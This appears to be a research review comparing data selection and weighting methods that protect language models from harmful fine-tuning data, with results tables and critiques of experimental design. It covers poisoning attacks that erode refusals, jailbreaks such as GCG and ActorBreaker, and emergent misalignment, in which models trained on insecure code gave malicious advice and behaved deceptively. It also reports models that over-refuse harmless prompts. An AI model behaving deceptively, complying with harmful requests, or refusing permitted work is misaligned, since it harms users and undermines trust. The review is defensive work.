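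On Llama-3, SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 13 points higher than random selection's and almost 5 points higher than SafeInstr's. If the test used all 330 of Qi and colleagues' prompts, chance could easily move each win rate by two or three points, so the lead over SafeInstr may be due to chance. On Merlinite, SafeInstr scored slightly higher than SEAL on HEx-PHI, but SEAL scored much higher on HH, 76.72 to 64.38. On Pythia, the smallest model, random selection had the highest HEx-PHI score. Combining SEAL with SafeInstr gave the best HEx-PHI scores on both larger models, which suggests that selecting data and adding safety examples help in different ways.

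SEAL also needed far more trusted data in this comparison, using 112,000 examples to set the weights, while SafeInstr needed only about 2,000 to 3,000. However, SafeInstr left all 22,000 potentially unsafe examples in the training data.

The test favoured SEAL in two ways. First, the good examples and the validation set both came from SlimOrca, while the potentially unsafe examples came from another dataset. A ranking that recognised only SlimOrca's style would have separated them well without measuring safety. Second, each method kept 80% of the data, which nearly matched SlimOrca's 80.4% share. Shen and colleagues don't report how many unsafe examples remained after selection.

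Using SlimOrca for validation also avoided the conflict between safety and usefulness described in earlier sections. The validation set contained ordinary instructions from the task's own dataset, so favouring examples that resembled these instructions also improved performance on the task.

The rankings transferred between models. Shen and colleagues ranked the data for Merlinite with a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, and a ranking from Pythia also improved Merlinite's safety. ScaleBiO's source weights, by contrast, differed widely between model families. Shen and colleagues attribute the transfer to the general safety and quality of the selected data. An obvious difference in style between two datasets may also explain it, since many models could detect such a difference.

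### What the win rate measures

A win rate of 69.29 on HEx-PHI means that GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the reference model's in about 69% of comparisons. It doesn't measure how often the model refused or answered harmfully, since the more courteous refusal may win when both models refuse, and one of two harmful answers still wins when both comply.

One of Shen and colleagues' examples is a request for help breaking into a company's database. The reference model says that it can't help but mentions online tutorials on hacking. The other model gives a plain refusal and wins. This comparison captures a difference in safety, but it would count as the same win if the reference model had written complete instructions. In another example, the model trained with DSIR replies only that the request is illegal, while the SEAL-trained model refuses at length and suggests reporting security flaws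 responsibly. Both answers are refusals, but Shen and colleagues consider the longer one the best because it offers an alternative.

The win rates therefore support the claim that SEAL improved answers relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but we can't tell from them whether its models would have had low harmful scores.

### Better data or less training

When a developer removes 80% of the data, the model takes fewer training steps and so has less opportunity to lose its refusals. Shen and colleagues also trained Merlinite on random subsets to separate this effect from the effect of good selection. The table shows the change in win rate relative to training on all the data. Safety is the average of HH and HEx-PHI, and the task is SlimOrca. The hours include time spent ranking the data.

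| Training data | Model that ranked the data | Safety gain (points) | Task gain (points) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | – | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| SEAL 20% | Pythia-2.8B | 14.5 | 4.7 | 17 |
| SEAL 20% | Phi-3-mini | 14.2 | 3.3 | 23 |
| Random 80% | – | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13 |
| SEAL 80% | Pythia-2.8B | 15.7 | 4.8 | 27 |
| SEAL 80% | Phi-3-mini | 19.1 | 5.8 | 33 |

Training on a random fifth of the data took three hours, compared with at least 17 for SEAL. It matched SEAL on safety even though roughly one in five of those examples was still potentially unsafe, so most or all of the safety gain at 20% could have come from training on less data. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on school maths problems with one example in five harmful, where larger training sets made the model more accurate but less safe.

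The ranking mattered when the developer kept most of the data. With 80% kept, SEAL's safety gain was 11 to 14 points larger than that of random selection. The Phi-3 ranking at 80% also had the highest gains in both safety and task performance, although the whole process took about twice as long as the 16 hours needed to train on all the data. A developer who fine-tunes several models on the same dataset could compute the ranking once and reuse it.

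Any test of data selection therefore needs a random subset of the same size as a control. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) compares SEAL with random selection at the same ratio, and *DataShield* (2026) includes a control to check whether safety gains come only from using fewer samples.

SEAL had much less effect on benign data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 49,900 examples from OpenOrca, keeping 90% of them. SEAL raised the average win rate over the three tests by 1.48 points compared with training on everything, and random selection raised it by 0.80. On HEx-PHI, random selection scored higher than SEAL, 53.48 to 52.58.

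The validation set may partly explain the small gain. It was a cleaned version of Alpaca, and fine-tuning on Alpaca had weakened the same model's refusals in Qi and colleagues' tests. A low loss on such data is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its refusals.

### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

Hu and colleagues treat both the example weights and the model's parameters as unknown, and ask which values are most probable given the fine-tuning data and the trusted validation set. With the notation used for SEAL, the logarithm of that probability is

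$$-\sum_{j} \ell^{\text{safe}}_j(w) \;-\; \sum_{i} p_i\,\big[\ell_i(w) - \ell_i(u)\big] \;+\; \log(\text{prior}) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first sum runs over the validation examples, and the prior expresses any belief about the weights and parameters before seeing the data. Apart from the prior and the relative importance of the two sums, this is SEAL's penalised objective with the sign reversed. Hu and colleagues also drop $\ell_i(u)$ on the ground that a model fitted to the training data would have a loss near zero. Each training step then has two parts:

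1. Update the model to reduce its loss on a batch of validation examples and on a weighted batch of fine-tuning examples.
2. Update each logit, lowering the weights of fine-tuning examples with high loss relative to the weighted average.

Both updates include a little random noise, which in theory makes the run sample from the range of probable weights and parameters instead of settling on a single best setting. Unlike SEAL, the method has no second training run, so the customer receives the model this run produces.

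The Bayesian formulation adds little to the weighting in the main experiments, because Hu and colleagues used a flat prior for the logits, which favours no value over another. When they replaced it with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior, the harmful score rose from 1.2 to between 20.1 and 21.8. They suggest that this prior restricted the weights too much, but the results don't fit that explanation well. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 pulls the logits towards its centre 10,000 times less strongly than one with a standard deviation of 0.1, yet the scores were almost the same, 20.1 and 20.2.

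The softmax function, by contrast, was essential. Because losses are positive, weights that can change independently all fall together, as the first section described. When one example in ten was harmful, softmax gave a harmful score of 1.2 and a task accuracy of 93.7%. Letting each weight vary separately between 0 and 1 gave a harmful score of 16.7 and an accuracy of 92.2%. With no limits on the weights, the harmful score was 16.5 and the accuracy was zero.

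The fall in all the weights could explain the accuracy of zero, which is also Llama2-7B's score on the task without fine-tuning. It doesn't explain the 92.2% accuracy, or why both alternatives were less safe than softmax.

### Results on mixed data

The next table gives results for three defences on the mixtures from the first section, which combine film-review sentences (SST2) with unsafe examples from BeaverTails. Plain fine-tuning reached a harmful score of 61.7 at the highest ratio of unsafe examples. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and training on the user's data, so it is a form of safety replay. Booster trains the model beforehand to resist simulated harmful fine-tuning.

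| Harmful ratio | Lisa, harmful score | Booster, harmful score | Scheduler, harmful score | Scheduler, task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 93.8 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 94.0 |
| 0.10 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 93.7 |
| 0.15 | 31.2 | 14.2 | 1.5 | 93.9 |
| 0.20 | 39.1 | 25.5 | 1.3 | 93.7 |

The scheduler's harmful score stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 as the harmful ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.20, a difference of only four answers out of 1,000 test prompts. At every ratio, task accuracy was at least as high as with the other two defences. At ratios from 0.3 to 0.9, the scheduler's harmful score never exceeded 1.6, while Booster's rose from 40.6 to over 75.

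When one in ten training examples was harmful, the scheduler also kept harmful scores low with other kinds of useful data: 1.1 with news classification, 2.0 with school maths problems and 2.3 with general instructions. The harmful score was 1.3 on Gemma2-9B and 0.9 on Qwen2-7B. These are strong results, but the validation set, the harmful training examples and the test prompts for the harmful score all came from versions of BeaverTails. A later section covers validation sets that resemble the attack less closely.

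DSIR did worse than plain fine-tuning in this setting, with a harmful score of 56.1 compared with 33.7 at a harmful ratio of 0.1. This is probably because the validation set pairs harmful requests with refusals. Harmful training examples contain similar requests, so they share more wording with the validation set than film reviews do. The scheduler avoids this problem because it measures the loss on the answer, and a model trained to refuse gives a compliant answer a low probability even when the request resembles those in the validation set.

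Hu and colleagues argue that gradual weights are better than SEAL's cutoff because the provider can't know how much of an upload is harmful. Gradual weights also limit the damage from misjudged examples, since a harmless example mistaken for a harmful one can still have some influence. The argument is reasonable, but they did not include SEAL among their baselines.

Nguyen and colleagues' method also uses the model's existing safety training to weight every example in a batch during fine-tuning. It adds an earlier stage, in which the provider trains the model so that small parameter changes only slightly lower its loss on known harmful examples. Similar examples in a later upload should then have small gradients at first and do less damage, even if their weights are too high. Unlike the scheduler, this stage requires a collection of harmful examples.

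The scheduler needs little extra computation. On one 40-gigabyte GPU, Hu and colleagues measured 2.04 minutes per pass, compared with 2.01 for plain fine-tuning, and memory use was nearly the same. They also built a version in which a network of 125 million parameters reads each example and outputs its logit, so a provider can weight new data without relearning the weights. After learning from SST2, the network assigned weights to new SST2 data and to news articles. Models fine-tuned with those weights had harmful scores of 2.5 and 2.8, respectively.

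### Weighting and safety replay

The scheduler trains the model on the validation set, so its low harmful scores could come from the example weights, the extra safety training, or both. Hu and colleagues removed each component in turn on SST2, with 30% of the examples harmful.

| Trains on the trusted set | Learns weights | Harmful score | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 78.1 | 93.8 |
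| Yes | No | 11.2 | 93.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2 | 93.3 |

Safety replay without weights gave a harmful score of 11.2. Adding the weights cut it to 1.2, or about 100 fewer unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that example weights improve safety beyond what replay achieves, but it comes from one task, one model and one ratio of harmful data.

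Removing the trusted set, as in the first row, removes both the replay and the signal that sets the weights. The scheduler can then give high weight to any example the model finds easy to fit, including harmful ones, so the 78.1 does not measure how well weights work without replay. A better test would use the trusted set to learn the weights, then fine-tune a fresh safety-trained model on the weighted data alone. SEAL has this two-stage structure, but Shen and colleagues measured win rates instead of harmful scores.

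The starting model also affects the interpretation. For the plain fine-tuning baseline, Hu and colleagues trained Llama2-7B first on the safety data and then on the user's data. They say the scheduler replaces this sequence with joint training on both, so the scheduler runs appear to have started from a model without that safety training. If so, the experiments show that a model can learn refusals and a task together from contaminated data, which differs slightly from preserving refusals it already has. Starting without safety training would also explain why the harmful score reached 78.1 without the trusted set.

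Replay might work better than it did in the replay-only run, which combined the trusted examples with the user's data without adjusting the proportions. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal data selection beats direct mixing when the mixing ratio is poorly tuned. A developer who tuned the ratio might close some of the gap between 11.2 and 1.2. But tuning would be difficult for a provider, because the best ratio probably depends on how much of the upload is harmful.

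Heavy safety replay can also make a model refuse too much. Hu and colleagues tested a model trained with the scheduler on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The model fully refused 21.2% of the harmless prompts, including one asking how to poison a character in the video game *The Witcher 3*, and partly refused another 2.4%. They attribute this to the base model's limited understanding of language, but they give no XSTest score for a model trained without the scheduler, and twenty training passes over refusals are an equally plausible cause.

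### When all the data are harmful

Hu and colleagues also report a harmful score of 1.8 when every fine-tuning example was harmful, compared with 76.6 for Booster. This is weaker evidence for weighting than it first appears, because softmax weights have a fixed sum and so can't all fall. In a dataset of 1,000 harmful examples, the average weight is the same as it would be in a dataset of 1,000 good ones.

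The scheduler could still have moved most of the weight to the mildest harmful examples, or to a few that BeaverTails had mislabelled. Hu and colleagues show the weight distribution at ratios up to 0.9, but not for this run. The other possible explanation is safety replay. For this run alone, they increased the trusted set from 1,000 to 5,000 examples to make the defence more stable. Without a comparison run with the same 5,000 examples and equal weights, the score of 1.8 is better evidence for replay than for weighting.

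The result at a harmful ratio of 0.9 fits the weighting explanation better. That dataset still has 100 useful examples, and the scheduler could give each of them up to ten times the average weight. The harmful score was 1.5 and task accuracy was 92.9%, so the model had learned the task. If all the data is harmful, there is no task to learn, and the provider would do better to reject the upload. Neither softmax weights nor SEAL's rule of keeping a fixed percentage can reject a whole dataset.

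### Difficult examples and unsafe ones

Both methods assume that a high loss is a sign of harm. A model that has learned to refuse has a high loss on compliant answers, but it may also have a high loss on a difficult proof, an unusual writing style or a rare language. The full loss gap, unlike the version that takes less compute, corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a model trained only on the fine-tuning data.

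The losses here are invented. The three examples have equal weights, and the last two columns show the direction and relative size of the change in each logit.

| Example | Loss under *w* | Loss under *u* | Gap | Change using the gap | Change using the loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review with a one-word label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.22 | +0.80 |
| Difficult maths problem | 1.40 | 1.35 | 0.05 | +0.17 | −0.50 |
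| Harmful request with a compliant answer | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.38 | −0.30 |

Weighting by the full gap reduces only the harmful example's weight. Weighting by the loss alone reduces the maths problem's weight more than the harmful example's, although training on safe data has hardly affected how well the model fits the maths problem.

SEAL's rankings suggest that such errors happen. Shen and colleagues print three of the lowest-ranked examples from the Llama-3 experiment. In one, the user asks for help training a dog to attack people and gets a sympathetic reply. In another, the reply correctly explains that a passage about an English village doesn't support a certain conclusion, though it oddly calls the user "sweetie". The third turns a piece of data into a sentence saying that the European University Association is headquartered in Brussels. A very similar task, writing a sentence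 from data about a coffee shop, was among the highest-ranked examples in the Merlinite experiment.

Shen and colleagues describe the lowest-ranked examples as either low in quality or harmful. Removing both may be acceptable to a developer who only wants good training data, but it is a drawback for one who wants to keep unusual but useful data, and an average win rate may not reveal it. The six printed examples from the bottom of two rankings are too few to estimate how often the method makes this mistake.

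We can learn little about the problem from the scheduler's main experiments. On SST2, the correct answer is a one-word label that the model soon learns to predict, while harmful answers are longer and vary in wording, so loss could separate the two even if it contained no information about safety. The tests on harder data are more informative. When one example in ten was harmful, accuracy on school maths problems was 18.3%, compared with 15.2% after plain fine-tuning, so the scheduler had not discarded the maths data in general. On general instructions, the usefulness score was 48.1, compared with 45.7, a difference of two or three answers on 104 test prompts.

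The examples most at risk are a difficult minority in an otherwise easy dataset. Even these tests could miss the problem, because losing those examples might barely affect average accuracy. If most of the useful examples are about equally difficult, the weighted average loss is high too, and they can keep their weight. Hu and colleagues found that most benign examples received high weights, but they did not examine those with low weights.

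The opposite mistake, letting a harmful example keep its weight, would be more dangerous. This could happen when the example has a low loss because its answer is short or predictable. Examples that each look harmless alone can also cause harm in combination, and a method that evaluates them one at a time may miss it.

Neither paper reports a direct test, which would involve labeling every example for both difficulty and harm, then comparing the weights of difficult harmless examples with those of easy harmful ones. Running this test with and without the second copy of the model would show how much accuracy is lost by omitting that copy to save computing resources.

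## Scoring data by its similarity to safe and harmful examples

SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler must train a model before ranking or weighting the data. A developer can instead score each example once, by comparing it with a reference set of safe or harmful examples, and then remove those with the worst scores. Some methods compare gradients, while others compare the model's internal states, which takes less compute because it needs only a forward pass.

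### Comparing gradients

LESS, one of the baselines in the ScaleBiO tests, ranks instruction data by how closely each example's gradient matches the gradients of a small target set. Xia and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by using LoRA, so that each gradient covers only the small added matrices. They wanted to improve a chosen skill, but the same method could rank data by its similarity to a target set of harmful answers.

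He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used a similar comparison to find ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. They gave each example *z* the score

$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the first ten tokens of the answer. The other two gradients are averages over reference sets that pair the same harmful instructions with compliant answers ($g_{\text{harm}}$) and with refusals ($g_{\text{safe}}$). Because the instructions are the same, much of what the two averages share cancels out, leaving mainly the difference between complying and refusing. A small training step on a high-scoring example makes compliance more likely relative to refusal. The method needs a backward pass for every example.

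Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient* that fine-tuning on the 100 benign examples with the highest scores raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were unusually common among the high-scoring ones.

This is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that 100 random benign examples did about as much damage as 100 with high gradient conflict. The training settings may explain the difference, since the choice of examples doesn't matter if training is aggressive enough for any 100 to break a model's refusals.

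### How SimpleLoRIF compresses gradients

Storing a full gradient for each of a million examples is impractical. SimpleLoRIF, the method of Reddy and colleagues, shortens the gradients in a way that roughly preserves their dot products. For each linear layer, an example's gradient is a matrix, built from the layer's inputs and the gradients that come back to its outputs. The method has three steps:

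1. Multiply the inputs and the returning gradients by fixed random matrices that shrink each to 32 dimensions. The layer's gradient becomes a 32 × 32 matrix with 1,024 entries.
2. Approximate this matrix by a product $uv^\top$ of two vectors with 32 entries each, which leaves 64 numbers to store.
3. Compare two examples by adding up $(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$ over the layers. This is the dot product of their compressed gradients.

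The researchers compute gradients for only the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass can stop early. They chose four after testing how well the scores predicted which maths questions a model would newly answer correctly after training, so they did not tune the number of blocks for safety. Computing the gradients for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs with a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

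SimpleLoRIF also omits the inverse Hessian. Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need it because they use only the order of the scores. But curvature can change the order, as the earlier example of sources A and B showed. The omission may still make little difference in practice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared rankings with and without an approximation of the curvature and found that including it helped only slightly.

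### Tracing misbehaviour to insecure code

Reddy and colleagues first tested SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 when they trained models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

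If gradients reveal the connection, the gradients of insecure code should resemble those of the harmful answers more than the gradients of secure code do. The researchers compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, scoring each by its average gradient similarity to harmful answers from a misaligned model. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

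| Model that computes the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After training | After training, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The connection was strong in Mistral and weak in Qwen. Before the insecure-code training, the test performed close to chance on both models, so it would have given little warning to a developer screening the data in advance. It is more useful for investigating a model that already behaves harmfully, though the results still depend on the reference answers. Comparing Qwen's gradients with Mistral's harmful answers reversed the ranking, so that secure code usually scored as more harmful than insecure code.

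### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues then used SimpleLoRIF to filter Tulu 3. Their reference set was 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of requests with safe and unsafe answers. They clustered these answers, scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the clusters, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

They trained four models on it and attacked them with GCG and ActorBreaker. GCG takes a harmful request and adds a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. ActorBreaker asks several innocent-looking questions that lead the model towards a harmful subject. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Two-sided score" is He and colleagues' score, which Reddy and colleagues also used to remove 20% of the data.

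| Model | All data, GCG | Random removal, GCG | Two-sided score, GCG | SafeTulu, GCG | Random removal, ActorBreaker | SafeTulu, ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 37.7 |

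SafeTulu had lower rates than random removal in all eight comparisons, by 2.7 to 15 percentage points. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen. On every model, more than a third of the ActorBreaker attacks still worked.

The SafeTulu models lost little usefulness. On six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, maths, coding and medicine, none scored more than 1.6 points below the same model trained after random removal, and Qwen scored 5.3 points higher on GSM8K. But three of the four models refused more harmless requests, by 2.7 to 5.5 points, while Qwen refused 4.6 points fewer.

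The amount of data removed also mattered. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG success rate was 33.7% with a tenth of the data removed, 30.3% with a fifth removed, and 39.0% with two-fifths removed, which was slightly worse than with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the largest cut removed examples that support safety.

Even the 20% cut removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the sources that teach the model how to handle harmful requests. One removed example shown in the paper is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. This probably happened because SafeTulu's score doesn't subtract similarity to a safe reference, so a refusal can score highly just because it concerns the same subject as a harmful answer.

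The two-sided score should correct for this, but it did worse in this test, possibly because averaging the whole harmful set into one gradient blurs different kinds of harm together. In SafeTulu, an example can score highly by resembling a single cluster. A two-sided score that also uses clusters is worth testing.

The other removals are hard to interpret. The filter removed maths solutions containing an error message from a failed program at 1.7 times the usual rate for their source, and it removed simple requests to write a Python function at a similarly raised rate. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may reinforce compliance, but stress that they found only a correlation. Removing just those examples and retraining would test the idea.

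### Comparing internal states

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), does not use gradients. The researchers first identify the layer that most affects refusals. They scale each layer's parameters up and down by 10% and 20%, then count how many harmless requests the model refuses from a set it tends to refuse by mistake. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B.

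LARF then takes the model's internal state at that layer after it has read an example, $r_i$, and computes

$$\cos(r_i, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_i, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are the average states for harmful requests with compliant answers and with refusals. DataRx's refusal score has the opposite sign and averages over all layers, but is otherwise much the same. A developer removes the examples with the highest LARF scores. Scoring Alpaca with Llama 3.1 took half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of GPU memory.

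To check the ranking, the researchers trained models on only the 1,000 examples each method ranked worst, so a higher attack success rate means better detection. With Llama 3.1 and Alpaca data, LARF's selection raised the rate on one benchmark from 3.5% to 39.0%. Random examples raised it to 18.5%, SEAL's lowest-ranked examples to 13.0%, and the two-sided gradient score's selection to 12.5%. Across three models, two datasets and three benchmarks, LARF had the highest rate, or tied for it, in 16 of 18 cases.

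Removing bad examples had a much smaller effect than training on them. The next table shows attack success rates, in percent, after removing examples at random or with LARF from a coding dataset and a medical question dataset.

| Model | Coding, random | Coding, LARF | Medical, random | Medical, LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0 | 22.0 | 29.3 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
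| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 20.5 |

On maths data, the two Llama models improved by less than a point or not at all. In every case, task accuracy was within about 0.7 points of the accuracy after random removal. A ranking can therefore find examples that do great damage on their own but don't account for most of the damage that the full dataset does.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, which represents each example as a vector. The vector joins the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at the first word of the answer. This gradient describes how the state would have to change to produce that answer, and it is far shorter than a gradient over all the parameters. An example's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for a harmful answer that the fine-tuned model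 has given.

Researchers hid harmful examples in the Alpaca dataset and tested whether RepT and LESS could find them. With Llama-2-7B, 98.8% of RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples were planted, compared with 24.0% for LESS. LESS did well only at the top of its ranking, where about nine of the first ten were harmful. The planted examples were openly harmful, though, and the reported comparison measures detection, not how much safer a model becomes after retraining without them.

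### Safety Optimal Transport

The methods so far score each example separately. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* learns weights for all the training examples together, so that the weighted data resemble a safe reference set and differ from a harmful one. It measures these similarities with a distance from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

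Let $w_i$ be the weight of training example *i*, and let the safe set have $N_s$ examples with a weight of $1/N_s$ each. A transport plan specifies how much weight $T_{ij}$ to move from training example *i* to safe example *j*. The cost $C_{ij}$ of moving one unit is the cosine distance between the model's internal states for the two examples. The distance from the weighted data $P_w$ to the safe set *Q* is then

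$$\mathrm{OT}(P_w, Q) = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = w_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_s}$$

With 50 safe examples, each must receive 2% of the weight, so the training data cannot get a low distance by matching only one kind of safe example. Safety Optimal Transport chooses the weights that minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w, Q) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w, M)$$

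where *M* is the harmful set. The first term pulls the data towards the safe examples and the second pushes them away from the harmful ones. The researchers set λ to 0.5.

These weights can also become too concentrated. If a developer minimised only the pull term, and did so exactly, only the training example nearest to each safe example would keep any weight, leaving at most 50 examples. The researchers smooth the transport plan, start from equal weights and use the final weights mainly to rank the examples. They keep the 4,000 highest-weighted examples out of 5,000 and fine-tune on those with a weighted loss. The method requires one forward pass per example through the original model, as well as optimising the weights.

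The final weights may have very little effect. The researchers renormalise them in proportion to $e^{w_i}$, but the original weights sum to one over 5,000 examples, so the average $w_i$ is 0.0002. If they applied this formula as written, an example with ten times the average weight would count only about 0.2% more than an average one. In their own test on SlimOrca, selection accounted for most of the reduction in harmfulness. Plain fine-tuning gave a harmfulness score of 0.426, selection without the weighted loss gave 0.205, and the full method gave 0.197.

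The main tests are valuable because they include both SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler. One training example in ten came from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, and the rest from one of four tasks. The safe set was 50 examples from the task, and the harmful set was 5,000 from BeaverTails. A language model judged the answers. The table shows harmfulness scores averaged over the four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is safer. The last two columns give accuracy on AG News, a news classification task.

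| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-8B, harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.65 | 87.6 | 90.4 |
| Random selection | 0.37 | 0.65 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| SEAL | 0.33 | 0.57 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 0.32 | 0.49 | 82.1 | 89.0 |
| DSIR | 0.12 | 0.25 | 75.7 | 82.7 |
| Safety Optimal Transport | 0.09 | 0.21 | 85.9 | 89.3 |

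SEAL was only slightly safer than random selection. The scheduler did far worse than in Hu and colleagues' own tests, where it used 1,000 refusals that closely matched the harmful training data. On SlimOrca with Llama, its harmfulness score was 0.648, worse than plain fine-tuning.

DSIR, which only matches short word sequences, came close to Safety Optimal Transport on safety but lost more accuracy. Its safety result suggests that much of the improvement could come from separating examples by style, which was possible because the safe set came from the same dataset as the useful examples, while the harmful examples came from elsewhere. SEAL's original test had the same weakness.

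Replacing the task examples in the safe set with safe examples from BeaverTails raised the harmfulness score on SlimOrca from 0.197 to 0.543, which was worse than with plain fine-tuning. The internal states cover the request as well as the answer, and BeaverTails consists largely of sensitive requests, so pulling the data towards its safe examples probably favoured red-teaming conversations over ordinary instructions. Changing the harmful set made almost no difference (0.194), but the pull towards safe examples was essential, since the push away from harmful ones gave a score of 0.441 on its own.

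### Removing and keeping influential examples

The most direct way to check a score is to retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples. Two teams that shared two researchers did this for emergent misalignment. They scored examples using data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard influence function, which, like the hypergradient, has $H^{-1}$ between two gradients. The usual target is the loss on one harmful answer, so the score can favour training examples that merely share the answer's wording or subject. *Concept Influence* instead targets a direction *v* in the model's internal state that represents a trait such as "evil". The gradient then shows how training on an example would change the strength of the trait.

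They also derive two cheaper scores that need no parameter gradients. Write $a(x,y)$ for the model's internal state when it reads request *x* with answer *y*, and let $\hat y$ be the answer the model would have given itself:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,\hat y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad v\cdot a(x,y)$$

Like DataRx's ranking, the first formula subtracts what the model already does, but the developer has to generate an answer to every request. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 57 for the second formula and 1,170 for the full method. The full method's figure excludes the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

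Kowal and colleagues tested all of these on four datasets (extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and mistaken maths), each half ordinary and half bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples always lowered the trait substantially. Concept Influence did best, although the scores that took less compute became unreliable on data very different from the test questions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples gave scores around ten times higher.

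They also filtered OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the score for multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67. Training on the safest 5%, as ranked by the method that needs the least compute, gave the same conversation score but an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, as it did in SEAL's tests.

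Paulo and colleagues asked whether all bad examples are equally harmful. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from below 5% to about 45%. To measure the examples' influence, they took ten answers to each test question and contrasted the gradients of the better answers with those of the worse, so that features common to all ten cancelled out. They averaged the results over 12 training runs for each selection.

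Removing a random 20% of the advice barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The differences were larger when the researchers kept only 5% of the data, with rates ranging from 20% up to 60% depending on which examples they selected. One of the most influential examples tells an aspiring marketer to avoid all courses, post at random on social media and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience.

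These results also show the limit of removal. When every example is bad, taking out the worst fifth still leaves a badly misaligned model.

Detecting bad examples turned out to be a different problem from finding the influential ones. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice better than an influence score did (AUC 0.9998 versus 0.917). Yet removing the examples that the influence score ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did. Success at finding planted examples, such as RepT's, therefore doesn't show that a method will protect a model.

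The most influential examples also differed between models. Paulo and colleagues compared rankings from models in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For wrong advice about cars, the correlations between most models were between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Repeating the calculation on the same model with a different random seed gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the difference between models. Scores from another model still helped to filter the data, but usually less than the model's own.

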